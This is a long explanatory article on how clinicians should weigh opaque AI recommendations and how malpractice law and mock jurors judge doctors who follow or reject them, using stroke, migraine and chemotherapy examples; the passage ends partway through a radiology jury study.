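# Opaque AI recommendations and clinical judgement: when a reasonable clinician should weigh, follow or override them

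## What is the choice between supplementing judgement and deferring to a model?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now help clinicians read scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, and choose diagnoses and treatments. Many give recommendations without reasons that a clinician could check. Doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the clinician should weigh such a recommendation as one more piece of evidence, alongside the history, examination and blood tests, or follow it as an authority. The choice affects both the patient's care and the clinician's legal liability, because a patient who is harmed may sue the clinician who made the decision for malpractice (careless medical treatment).

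Take a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that may be due to a stroke. Either a clot or a bleed can cause a stroke, and the drug t-PA dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse, so the patient has a CT scan of the brain. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding and the patient receives t-PA. The patient does have a bleed, suffers irreversible brain damage and sues.

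In the 2026 paper *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, researchers from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall presented this invented case to 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% of the jurors who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, thought she had failed in her duty of care, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

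If there is no bleed but the radiologist defers to a false alarm, the team withholds t-PA from a patient whose clot it might have dissolved. This patient can sue too, and the radiologist would have to explain why she dropped her own correct reading in favour of the model's. Agreeing with the model does not protect her when both are wrong, either. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which half the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the legal scholar Berz (2026) makes the same point about doctrine: a doctor who blindly relies on an output that contradicts the clinical signs may fall below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same field and circumstances.

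### What the clinician cannot know, and what she can

An AI model is opaque when its user cannot trace why it gave a particular output, even if the user knows how accurate it has been. Commercial secrecy or a user's lack of technical training can make a model opaque, but *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes two forms of opacity that persist even when an expert has full access. Training opacity means that experts cannot work out how the training data produced the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. Tiny changes in the data, even in the order in which the model receives them, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. A diagnostic model may contain millions of parameters, and reading them would not help a radiologist understand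 its output for a particular scan.

Inference opacity is the kind that causes the problem in the stroke case. Two radiologists who disagree about a scan can point to the same grey spot and argue about whether it is blood or calcium, but a flag with no explanation gives a radiologist nothing specific to dispute. Hatherley and colleagues report that the philosopher Maya Krishnan calls this the reconciliation problem, in which a clinician who cannot see the reasons behind an output has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

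They think information about a model's reliability can still help to justify accepting an output or overriding it (acting against it), even when the clinician cannot see how the model works. Berz makes a similar distinction between "pre-deployment transparency", the information available before anyone uses the tool, and "post-deployment interpretability", the means of understanding a single output. Before the patient arrives, a hospital can find out which patients and kinds of scan the developer intended the model for, where the training data came from, and how the model performed in validation (tests on patients whose data were not used to build it). Whether this information is enough without an explanation of the individual output is a separate dispute.

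In practice, clinicians often lack information about a model that could be known. One evaluation of 100 commercial radiology products found peer-reviewed evidence of clinical efficacy for only 36. Berz adds that clinicians can seldom judge whether a training set resembles their own patients, and that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor using it.

### A classifier, a risk score and a language model

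The stroke case involves an imaging classifier, software that sorts scans into categories such as "bleed" and "no bleed". *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three such products on 3,902 head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. All three had regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States. The best, made by Aidoc, caught 90% of the bleeds, and the weakest caught 61%. One of the other products also raised 17 false alarms that the reviewing experts could not trace to a vessel, calcification, imaging artefact or any other cause.

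A risk score gives a number or an alert instead of a label. Hospitals use early-warning systems such as Sepsis Watch and TREWS to estimate a patient's chance of developing sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) suggest that clinicians accepted these two systems partly because anyone who distrusted them could easily ignore them. However, a low score or the absence of an alert does not always mean the patient is safe. Berz cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and attributes such failures to models that are trained on old records, incorporate little physiology and so perform badly on abnormal vital signs.

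Language models can propose a diagnosis or a treatment from a whole case history. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, announced in 2025, reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter as high. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but it usually remains opaque, because a fluent rationale may not be the process that produced the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical evidence on explanations in general and finds that almost every kind changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

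Whatever the type of model, it is also much harder to say how often its treatment advice is right than how often it reads a brain scan correctly. Experts can usually establish whether a scan shows a bleed. Sivaraman and colleagues studied the AI Clinician, a sepsis model that assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The patient receives one course of treatment, so nobody sees what the other 24 would have done.

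### Four ways to measure error

When a question has a right answer, four rates describe a model's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have head scans and 100 of them have a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model clears the scan | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The radiologist knows the model's output but not whether the patient has the condition, so she needs to know how often positive and negative results are wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong,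 here 10 of 820, or about 1.2%.

So a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong in half of its alarms and in very few of its all-clears. These rates also depend on how common the condition is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, the same model would give 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, a false discovery rate of 68%.

A small difference in specificity can mean a large difference in false alarms. In the Stockholm data, the best product had a specificity of 99.0% and raised 39 false alarms and 159 true ones. The weakest had a specificity of 97.2% and raised 105 false alarms and 108 true ones.

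### Four postures towards a recommendation

Much of the argument about "trusting AI" doesn't distinguish between degrees of reliance on a recommendation. It helps to separate four, which are, from least to most reliance, confirmatory use, weighed use, presumptive deference and full deference. The first two are forms of supplementary use, in which the recommendation is an input to the clinician's own judgement. In the other two, the clinician hands the decision to the model, conditionally in presumptive deference and unconditionally in full deference.

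Confirmatory use means acting on the recommendation only when it agrees with what the clinician would have done anyway. In the stroke case, the radiologist sees no bleed, the model flags one, and the patient still gets t-PA. Using the model this way can make her more confident or save her time, but it can't lead her to correct a mistake.

Under weighed use, the recommendation shifts the clinician's judgement in proportion to its reliability, which depends heavily on the product. Counts published by Järlevi and colleagues allow a rough calculation for scans that the first radiologist had called clear. When Aidoc's product flagged such a scan, there was a bleed between 30% and 49% of the time (17 true flags against 18 to 39 false ones). The figure is a range because the counts do not show how many of the product's false alarms were on scans that the radiologist had also wrongly flagged. For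 one of its competitors, the figure was 3% or 4%. The first readers were mostly trainees and not all the patients were suspected of having a stroke, so the numbers would not carry over exactly. Still, a one-in-three chance of a bleed is more than enough reason to withhold t-PA until a second radiologist has looked at the scan. A 3% or 4% chance justifies another careful look at the flagged region, but perhaps no further delay, since a patient with a clot loses brain tissue in the meantime.

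Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI should supplement clinical judgement because medicine is concerned with why something is so, while machine learning finds correlations. Until medical practice can reconcile the two, they say, AI should be one of the doctor's tools. Their case has little to do with error rates. They also set out the obvious reply, from the philosopher Alex John London, that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works.

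Under presumptive deference, the clinician follows the recommendation by default and departs from it only for a specific reason. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists four such reasons for models that have earned the status of an authority: the case may lie outside the model's validated domain, there may be evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority may disagree, or the user may hold evidence that the model plausibly did not consider. Deferring unless one of these exceptions applies is considerably stronger than weighed use, although Lange presents the rule as a "total evidence" view, in which the output is a contributory reason to combine with one's own.

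Under this rule, the radiologist's failure to see the flagged bleed would not normally be enough reason to go ahead with t-PA, so treatment would be delayed. She could go ahead if she recognised the flagged region as a known source of false alarms, such as the falx (a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain) or the nearby venous sinuses. Together, these accounted for 85 of the 110 structures that the weakest Stockholm product wrongly flagged. The exception for comparably reliable humans is harder to define. The specialists who gave the second reading in Stockholm caught 95.5% of bleeds, more than any of the three products. If such a specialist counts as her own comparable authority, her disagreement alone is enough to defeat the presumption, and the rule has little effect.

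Full deference means following the recommendation whatever the clinician thinks. Lange, who rejects this position, calls it "AI Preemptionism", meaning that the output replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for deference is that if a source has a reliably better track record than yours, mixing in your own opinion will, on average, make the result worse. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Bjerring and Busch making a similar argument, that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source "should treat it as an expert" and align her verdicts with it.

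Full deference would have saved the patient in the opening case, but it would also withhold t-PA after every false alarm and discard the corrections that humans make. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicentre study, the AI caught all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught all 45 that the AI missed. A hospital that obeyed the AI would have missed 45 bleeds instead of 12. The track-record argument requires the AI to be better than the clinician and their errors to overlap enough that the clinician has little to add, and neither condition held in this study.

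### What a patient has to prove

In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove four things: the clinician owed them a duty of care, the clinician breached it by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused an injury, and the law compensates for that kind of injury. The patient must show that breach and causation are more likely than not.

In the stroke case, duty and harm are easy to establish. Causation is harder because the patient was already bleeding at the time of the scan. The patient must show that with a competent reading they would not have been given t-PA, and that this would have prevented all or some of the damage. Most of the dispute, however, is over breach of duty.

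Negligence law, as Berz puts it, imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can turn out to be wrong, so an error is not necessarily a breach. Courts have their own tests for what a competent clinician would have done, but they apply them to the moment of decision. At that moment the radiologist had her own reading of the scan, the flag, and whatever she knew or should have known about the model's error rates, but she did not know that the patient was bleeding. Overriding a product whose flags on apparently clear scans are right 3% or 4% of the time may therefore be quite defensible, while overriding one that is right a third of the time, after a single glance, may not be, even though the two patients suffer the same injury. Luck also affects who faces a claim, because a radiologist who carelessly dismisses a false flag has injured nobody, while a careful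 colleague who dismisses a true one may spend years defending a reasonable decision.

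## What does malpractice law imply for following or rejecting a recommendation?

Whether the radiologist in the stroke case breached her duty depends on what a competent colleague would have done at that moment. Judges and jurors rarely know enough medicine to decide this alone, so American and English courts both start from the opinion of the medical profession. This favours clinicians who do what their colleagues do, whatever a model recommends, although both legal systems leave some room for well-founded departures from common practice.

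### From custom to competence in the United States

In ordinary negligence cases, American courts don't accept common practice as a complete defence. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device.

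Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that twentieth-century legal scholars all believed that customary practice set the standard of care in medicine, so doctors, unlike tug owners, were not negligent if they had done what others in their field usually did. Defenders of the rule argued that lay jurors should not be able to condemn what most doctors did, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients ahead of profit. Peters disputes both points. Studies of verdicts suggest that jurors treat medical evidence carefully and tend to give doctors the benefit of the doubt, and many doctors now earn more by doing more procedures.

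Custom is also hard to prove. The patient normally needs an expert witness, usually a doctor in the same field, to testify about what the defendant should have done. These experts often don't know what fraction of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did. Many judges therefore let them testify about whether the care was "acceptable", without asking what is usual.

By 2000, according to Peters, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test, together about 40% of the states. He adds that most states now have standard jury instructions with similar wording. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, say every state does. Peters thinks a precise count is virtually impossible because many states' courts use confusing or conflicting language.

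Even where custom sets the standard of care, a doctor need not do what most practitioners would have done. LSU Law explains that courts recognise the respectable minority rule, also called the "two schools of thought" doctrine, which protects a clinician who follows a practice accepted by a reputable minority of the profession.

States differ on how much support a practice needs. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a law review article on the doctrine, identifies three versions, which require a "considerable number" of supporters, a "respectable minority", or the approval of a "reasonable and prudent doctor". In Chidester, a case the article discusses, a patient claimed that a surgeon should not have used a tourniquet during an operation. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the doctrine protects a treatment only if a considerable number of respected and recognised experts support it. A new AI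 tool with a few expert users might therefore meet the test in one state and fail it in another.

In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. A restatement is a summary of the law that courts can choose to adopt. Section 5 defines the standard of care as the care that comparable clinicians would consider competent in a comparable situation, which may differ from what they usually do.

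Peters, who advised the drafters, supports the change because a test based on custom threatens doctors who innovate on good evidence and protects those whose methods are obsolete. For example, fifteen years after a major study showed that rigorous glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was receiving the recommended number of annual tests. If custom sets the standard, a doctor who neglects these tests can argue in defence that many other doctors neglect them too.

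It is less clear how much power the restatement gives jurors. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a medical journal article by Aaron and colleagues, who think jurors can sometimes override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. Hall, one of the three scholars who drafted the restatement, writes in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that professional standards still determine professional negligence and that jurors cannot replace them with their own.

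These positions are compatible if we distinguish what doctors do from what they consider competent. Jurors may reject a widespread practice when experts testify that the profession considers it inadequate, but they can't invent a standard that no doctor holds. The immediate effect may be small because the drafters' comments describe prevailing practice as "usually" competent, and Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on it. When Hall wrote in February 2026, the institute had not yet published the final text.

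### Bolam and Bolitho in England

English courts hold that a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. This test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam was a psychiatric patient whose doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. They used neither relaxant drugs nor manual restraint to control the convulsions, and he was severely injured. The doctors were not negligent, because medical opinion at the time was divided about these precautions.

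On its own, this test would let a group of doctors defend almost any practice by agreeing with one another. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest court, made clear that the test has a limit. A two-year-old boy was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and the doctor responsible for him did not come when a nurse called her. His breathing then failed, and he suffered brain damage and later died. The hospital accepted that the doctor should have come, but she said her absence had made no difference, because she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his windpipe to keep it open) even if she had been there.

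The family could therefore win only if a decision not to intubate would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed about that. The judges held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, even if the experts are distinguished. They found the opinion against intubation defensible, so the family lost. Berz notes that Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the main judgment, saw this as a clarification of Bolam, because a body of opinion without a logical basis could hardly be "responsible". When a practice has both risks and benefits, the experts must have weighed them against each other.

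Courts occasionally reject expert evidence that defends a clinician's decision. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a general practitioner visited a man who was still unwell after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital. An expert defended the decision because the chance of a serious problem was small. The court found the decision indefensible because the possible harm was grave and hospitals had the means to investigate.

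Applied to AI, these cases mean that a doctor can't defend a nonstandard treatment merely by showing that a model recommended it. She needs experts to testify that responsible doctors would have relied on that model for such a patient, and to give a sensible reason, such as its performance in validation on similar patients. A doctor who overrides the model is easier to defend while most colleagues would do the same, but her experts must also give a better reason than habit.

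### Eight outcomes for one migraine patient

No American or English decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly address a clinician's reliance on an AI recommendation. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (October 2025), an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company said there had been no documented US malpractice case centred on AI.

In England, the first claims that identify AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service. Sokol reports this in a September 2026 article cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The claims are allegations, not rulings, so predicting how a court would treat reliance on AI still requires reasoning from general malpractice law.

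Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through eight scenarios that differ in whether the model recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. In a later version of the analysis, the patient has chronic migraines and the doctor must choose between two fictional drugs. Oldrug is the standard treatment and has moderate, well-known side effects. Regulators have approved Newdrug only for another use, in cancer patients. Observational studies, which do not assign treatments at random, suggest that Newdrug may reduce migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe and the usual advice is not to prescribe it for migraine.

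The example assumes that one drug will help this patient and the other will injure them.

| Scenario | Model recommends | Is the model right? | Doctor's response | Patient receives | Result | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Yes | Follows | Oldrug | Recovers | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Yes | Rejects | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| 3 | Oldrug | No | Follows | Oldrug | Injured | No |
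| 4 | Oldrug | No | Rejects | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Yes | Follows | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| 6 | Newdrug | Yes | Rejects | Oldrug | Injured | No, but this could change |
| 7 | Newdrug | No | Follows | Newdrug | Injured | Yes, but this could change |
| 8 | Newdrug | No | Rejects | Oldrug | Recovers | No |

Liability requires both an injury and care below the standard. Half of the patients recover, so they have no claim. Two others are injured by Oldrug (scenarios 3 and 6), but their doctors gave standard care. That leaves the two patients injured by Newdrug, one whose doctor rejected the model's advice (scenario 2) and one whose doctor followed it (scenario 7).

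In all of these cases, a doctor is liable only if they prescribe Newdrug and it does harm, whatever the model recommends. A doctor who cared only about avoiding liability would therefore prescribe Oldrug to every patient and use the model only to confirm that choice. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the 2019 article as calling this confirmatory use the "safest" way to use medical AI from a liability perspective. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the article, gave the same advice to Medical Economics (2025).

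The legally safest choice for a doctor can be bad for patients. Suppose the model recommends Newdrug to 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If their doctors follow it, 80 patients recover and 20 are injured, and all 20 may have a good claim. If the doctors prescribe Oldrug instead, 20 patients recover and 80 are injured, but none of the injured has a good claim. The doctors avoid 20 possible lawsuits, but 60 more patients are injured. An untreated migraine may be much less serious than a severe side effect of Newdrug, so a careful doctor might still prefer Oldrug on medical grounds. But the legal incentive to prescribe Oldrug would be the same even if the model were right about 99 of the patients.

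Using a model only to confirm their own decisions may save doctors time, but patients lose the benefit of advice that is better than standard care. As Ridley reports, Price and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly recommends a higher dose of a drug than the doctor would choose. The more a model outperforms doctors, the more often it will disagree with them, so those who use it only for confirmation will discard more good advice. Hospitals also have less reason to buy a model if doctors are afraid to act on its most useful recommendations.

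The table is deliberately simple, and it overstates how easily a court would find a doctor liable for prescribing Newdrug. Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that regulators have not approved. Peters estimates that one prescription in five is "off-label" in this way. The patient would still need an expert to testify that prescribing Newdrug for this migraine fell below the standard of care, and the doctor's expert could reply that the observational studies justified it.

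A bigger limitation is that the table fits treatment much better than diagnosis. The migraine doctor can always prescribe Oldrug because it is her profession's standard treatment, but there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed. The radiologist in the stroke case has to read the scan competently, which may include taking proper account of a flag from a product that is often right. If she dismisses the flag after a single glance, she can't defend herself by saying that radiologists customarily rely on their own reading. Confirmatory use therefore gives her weaker legal protection than it gives the migraine doctor.

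### Why a defence may arrive before a duty

Price and colleagues identify the legal outcomes of scenarios 6 and 7 as the most likely to change. In both, the model recommends Newdrug although Oldrug is standard care. If doctors came to accept reliance on the model, a doctor who followed it and injured her patient with Newdrug would have a defence, while one who rejected it and injured her patient with Oldrug might become liable.

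HealthExec quotes a prediction that following AI advice will become a malpractice defence "well before physicians are held liable" for rejecting it. The reason is the respectable minority doctrine. A doctor who followed the model can defend herself by showing that one respectable group of colleagues would have done the same, whereas the patient of a doctor who rejected it has to show that no respectable group would still have prescribed Oldrug.

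If 20% of headache specialists followed the model when it recommended Newdrug and the other 80% prescribed Oldrug regardless, the 20% could argue that they were a respectable minority. The 80% would be safe because they were the majority. If the percentages were reversed, the respectable minority doctrine would protect the doctors who prescribed Oldrug. They would become vulnerable only if their group shrank so much that a court no longer considered it respectable.

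This defence may not help the first doctors who follow a model's nonstandard advice, since it depends on a group that does not exist yet. Price and colleagues expect acceptance to come separately for each specialty and application, helped by regulatory clearance, recommendations from professional societies and practice guidelines. Jurors may accept AI advice sooner than doctors do. Gerke points to a study in which potential jurors already considered it reasonable to follow an AI recommendation.

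The restatement came after the 2019 analysis and could help both kinds of claim. If the test is what peers regard as competent, an expert can defend a doctor who followed a well-validated model even though few colleagues use it yet. An expert for the other doctor's patient can argue that Oldrug is obsolete even though most doctors still prescribe it. English courts could reach a similar result under Bolitho if the case for Oldrug no longer made sense.

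Even so, the prediction about timing looks sound. Under the restatement, a doctor is still not liable if her conduct met any standard that her peers find acceptable, and the patient has the burden of proof. American jury verdicts also support the prediction. Peters reports that patients win only about half of the cases that independent medical reviewers think they should win, and about a third of those the reviewers consider a toss-up. A patient whose only complaint is that the doctor chose standard care over a model's advice would probably have a toss-up at best.

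### Guidelines and drug labels as a precedent

Courts have plenty of experience with written advice that a doctor can follow or ignore, though they may have none with AI recommendations. The closest comparisons are practice guidelines, which professional or official bodies issue for particular conditions, and prescription drug labels.

Under section 6(b) of the restatement, guidelines are more useful to the doctor than to the patient. Hall gives an example from breast-cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent group of experts, advises that women without an elevated risk do not need a mammogram more than once every two years. A doctor tells a low-risk patient that she does not need one every year. Twenty months after her last scan, the patient learns that she has stage 3 cancer, and she sues with the support of an expert who prefers annual screening. The doctor's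 compliance with the guideline is enough to get the defence to a jury, even if the doctor has no expert on the standard of care.

If the patient has no expert witness and relies on the American Cancer Society's recommendation of annual screening, her claim fails. Hall's justification is that there is often more than one acceptable way to treat a patient. Following one of them is good evidence of competence, but departing from it proves little, because the doctor may have followed another.

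Stewart and Peck, two plaintiffs' lawyers who took part in the restatement project, think this is unfair. They argue that a guideline is hearsay, a statement by people the other side can't cross-examine, and that no court has treated guidelines as the standard of care. They add that many guidelines contradict one another or come from bodies with conflicts of interest. Hall replies that the other side can still attack a guideline through its own experts, and that the alternative is to rely on witnesses the parties' lawyers have picked. The drafters concede that section 6(b) rests more on general principles than on extensive case law, so courts may not adopt it. Hall's argument about the imbalance is still strong, because it follows from what each side has to prove.

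Drug labels have a longer history in court. *Spensieri v. Lasky*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1999, concerned Roberta Spensieri, who had irregular bleeding while taking birth control pills. Her doctor first increased the dose. When the bleeding returned, he prescribed another oestrogen drug after a phone call, without seeing her. Within a month, at 29, she had a stroke that left her quadriplegic and unable to speak.

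At trial, Spensieri's lawyers tried to use the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a yearly compilation of drug companies' product information, to prove the standard of care by itself. It warned that a higher dose of oestrogen might increase the risk of clots. The trial judge excluded it, the jury found for the doctors, and the Court of Appeals agreed with the judge. Drug companies write this information partly to satisfy regulators, advertise their products and limit their own liability, so accepting it as sufficient proof would let manufacturers set the standard instead of doctors. The court added that the information makes sense only in the context of a particular patient's condition, which an expert has to explain. Spensieri's expert was allowed to rely on the book in forming his opinion, and he did so.

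In Minnesota, under *Mulder v. Parke Davis & Co.* (1970), a doctor's departure from the manufacturer's recommendations on a drug label is enough for a finding of negligence if a medical witness testifies that the departure caused the injury, unless the doctor rebuts it. By contrast, courts in New Jersey, Hawaii and Utah let jurors consider the label only alongside expert testimony.

An AI recommendation resembles the book that the New York court excluded, in that it usually comes from a company with commercial interests and nobody can cross-examine it. Unlike the book, it concerns an individual patient, which answers part of the court's objection. But an expert can explain what a warning about clots means for a 29-year-old with abnormal bleeding, whereas an expert interpreting an opaque model has only its output and past accuracy to work with. In *The new malpractice frontier*, the law professor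 David Simon doubts that courts will soon accept an AI's output as proof of what the doctor should have done. He says the AI itself would first have to be the standard of care.

A guideline that endorses a particular model would carry much more weight, because it would reflect the profession's opinion of the tool. Under the restatement, it would help a doctor who followed the model more than it would help a patient suing a doctor who did not. English courts put somewhat more pressure on a doctor who departs from official guidance, such as guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). According to Berz, compliance is ordinarily strong evidence of reasonable practice unless the guidance is flawed, and a doctor who departs from it without an explanation may be found in breach of duty.

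Berz applies this to a doctor who orders no further tests because they relied on a diagnostic tool that missed a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would be reasonable on the face of it. The defence would be weaker if the patient fell outside the tool's intended use, or if the instructions said to check such results. If the tool had no regulatory approval, using it could itself be strong evidence of negligence.

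## How do jurors and medical experts judge a clinician who followed or rejected the model?

The eight migraine scenarios suggest that a doctor who gives standard care is legally safe whatever a model recommends. That prediction is based on legal doctrine, and the people who apply the doctrine may reach a different conclusion. In the United States, jurors usually decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In Germany, judges decide, but they routinely appoint an independent medical expert and give that expert's opinion great weight. Because there are so few real AI cases to study, researchers have asked members of the public and doctors to judge hypothetical ones.

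### The wrong dose of chemotherapy

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. In the scenario, a woman has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). Her doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, all of which ended with the patient harmed, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

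The doctors' scores did not depend only on whether they gave standard care. The doctor who followed the model's advice to give the standard 900 mg scored highest, at 5.77, and the doctor who rejected that advice and gave 4,500 mg scored lowest, at 3.87. But the doctor who gave 4,500 mg on the model's advice scored 5.09, while the one who gave 900 mg against its advice scored 4.55. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

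The ratings clustered around a single peak in every version, and most participants said that both the model and standard care mattered to them. This suggests that the averages don't conceal two camps that each cared about only one. The pattern was also the same when participants judged whether most physicians would have made the same decision, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the legal standard is reasonable care or customary care.

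Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants and two German groups. One German group came from the general public. The other consisted of physicians from four academic hospitals, who acted as the court's expert. All participants learned that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so they only had to judge whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision. After excluding people who did not finish or failed attention checks, the researchers analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

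The table gives the average ratings, with the 2020 results for comparison.

| Model recommends | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
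| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The journal printed the physicians' score as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. The reported differences between the groups imply that the correct value is 6.07.

All three newer groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. For nonstandard advice, no group clearly preferred either response. The next table shows how much higher they rated accepting than rejecting, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data).

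| | Standard advice | Nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2023 | 0.71 (0.45 to 0.97) | 0.13 (−0.14 to 0.41) |
| German adults | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.76) | −0.14 (−0.39 to 0.10) |
| German physicians | 0.72 (0.14 to 1.30) | 0.28 (−0.20 to 0.75) |

A doctor who rejects standard advice both goes against the model and departs from standard care. Averaging the ratings separates the two effects. American adults in 2023 rated doctors 0.42 points higher for following the model and 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. Accepting standard advice meant doing both, so doctors who accepted it scored 0.71 points higher than those who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, a doctor could do only one of the two, and the gap in favour of accepting it shrank to 0.13 points.

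The German public gave more credit for the standard dose (0.33) than for following the model (0.19). The German physicians did the opposite, giving 0.22 for the standard dose and 0.50 for following the model. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that both considerations influenced all three groups, but the evidence is weak for the physicians, because their 0.22 for the standard dose could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23) and the researchers recruited fewer of them than they had hoped. These physicians may have cared little about whether the dose was standard.

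The researchers also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent. Their test counts two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the lay groups. This threshold is so generous that the German public's gap of 0.51 for standard advice would also pass, although the researchers treat that gap as a real difference. Judging by the confidence intervals, which are a better guide, any preference laypeople had about nonstandard advice is probably smaller than half a point, but the physicians may have had a considerable preference for accepting it.

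In this scenario, confirmatory use means giving the standard dose every time. The 2019 legal analysis described confirmatory use as the safest way to use a model, but these participants did not judge it more leniently than following the model every time.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Among American participants, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI use became more common. The later participants came from a different survey panel, so the fall may be weak evidence of a change in public opinion, but it doesn't support the prediction.

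In the replication, even the lowest-rated decision scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every group. The average participant therefore leaned towards agreeing that a careful doctor could have made it, so a low rating does not amount to a finding of negligence.

The physicians' ratings matter because experts are powerful in courts without juries. *Medical Liability*, a review of a year of judgments by the civil court of Rome, found that judges fully accepted the conclusions of the court's expert in 241 of the 260 cases that had one. The German physicians were lenient, and their ratings were about two-thirds of a point higher than the American public's. But they were volunteers from academic hospitals, and a court would probably choose someone with more experience of the particular cancer and of giving evidence.

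### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues studied diagnosis rather than treatment. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI was wrong.

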